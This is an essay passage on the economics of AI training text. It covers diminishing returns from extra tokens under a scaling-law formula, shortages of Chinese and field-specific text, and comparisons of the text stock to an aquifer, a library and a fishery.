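A barrel of oil of a given grade contains about the same amount of energy however many barrels its buyer has already burned, but the value of a token depends on what the model has already learned. In the standard formula for loss, the part that more text can reduce is B/D^β, where D is the number of tokens. Suppose β is 0.3 and the term is 0.100 at 10 trillion tokens, which is close to what the constants fitted in 2022 imply. Doubling the dataset multiplies the term by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, so loss falls by 0.019. The next doubling also removes 19% of what is left, but it takes twice as much new text and lowers loss by only 0.015.

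| Dataset (trillion tokens) | Data term | Fall in loss per extra trillion tokens since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | – |
| 20 | 0.081 | 0.0019 |
| 40 | 0.066 | 0.0008 |
| 80 | 0.054 | 0.0003 |
| 160 | 0.044 | 0.0001 |
| 320 | 0.035 | 0.00005 |

By the last row, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock, an extra trillion tokens lowers loss by less than 3% as much as it did in the first doubling. An unlimited supply of similar text could lower loss by only another 0.035, about half the reduction between 10 trillion and 320 trillion tokens. Ordinary text will therefore already be much less valuable to developers when they reach the limit. In that respect, running out of text is less worrying than running out of oil, because the last barrels are usually in as much demand as the first.

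By the same arithmetic, progress from text would slow. Enlarging a dataset 2.4-fold cuts the data term by 23%, but enlarging it by 10%, the most that new writing is likely to add in a year, cuts it by less than 3%. Small differences in loss can correspond to noticeable differences in what a model can do.

The formula assumes that new text resembles old text, but some does not. A model learns almost nothing from the thousandth pancake recipe but may learn a great deal from the first description of a new virus. Jones and Tonetti cite a similar finding from a study of sales forecasts at Amazon. Forecasts for a product improved with more weeks of data on that product, but hardly improved with data on more products in the same category. A developer short of one kind of text therefore cannot simply substitute another.

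### Shortages by language and field

Chinese is the most prominent example. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts it at 1.3% of web content, compared with almost half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If Chinese also makes up 1.3% of the usable text on the indexed web, that is about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens. A developer that used only Chinese text would have run out about five years before one that used every language.

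The 1.3% figure is only a rough guide, however, because its source, W3Techs, counts websites rather than words, and estimates of language shares vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures for English of 20%, 45% and 59%. Much Chinese writing is also on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which Stan reports do not share data with outside developers, so the shortage is partly a lack of access to text that already exists.

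Stan writes that the shortage of Chinese text, unlike the shortage of chips, has no hardware workaround, but developers can ease it by mixing languages. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are far more than Chinese websites alone could supply, and mixing also lets developers repeat the scarcer language more often, as in the experiments with German. What a model learns about programming from English pages helps it answer questions in Chinese. Unlike exporting oil, translating text adds to the supply in one place without reducing it in another.

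Translation cannot supply what nobody wrote in the source language, such as the details of a provincial court's practice or the slang of a particular city. The shortage is worse for languages with fewer writers, which lack both the text and a government able to pay for more. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build training datasets by 2028 for fields including manufacturing, energy, healthcare and farming. Companies and hospitals hold many of the records in these fields, so a shortage of public text in them would be hard to relieve in any language.

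A single worldwide date for running out of text doesn't show that some languages and fields have been short of it for years. These local shortages are less serious than they look, because general-purpose models can apply what they learn from English text.

### A fishery, an aquifer or a library?

Grossman compares training text to an aquifer. Both are large, old stocks that refill slowly and can be polluted, in the case of text by machine-written material on the web. But pumping water from an aquifer lowers the level for every other well, while training on text doesn't use it up. Polluted water also spoils the clean water it mixes with, whereas an archive from 2021 stays clean whatever people publish later.

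A library is a better comparison than an oil field for the existing stock of text. Any number of people can learn from the same books, but they learn less from a second reading than from the first, and a reader who has finished the collection must wait for new books or look elsewhere. A library can also refuse entry, and it may have thousands of novels but nothing on some practical subjects. The comparison works less well for new writing. Library readers do not normally stop authors from writing, and libraries pay for their copies. A chatbot, however, can answer the questions that once brought people to a writer's website, and the writer may earn nothing from it.

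The flow of new text is more like a fishery than an oil field, because heavy use now can reduce later supply. But while a fish stock can recover if boats catch less, training on less text would not bring anyone back to Stack Overflow. People stopped posting there partly because they could get answers elsewhere, so restoring the flow depends on giving them a reason to publish, such as payment or readers.
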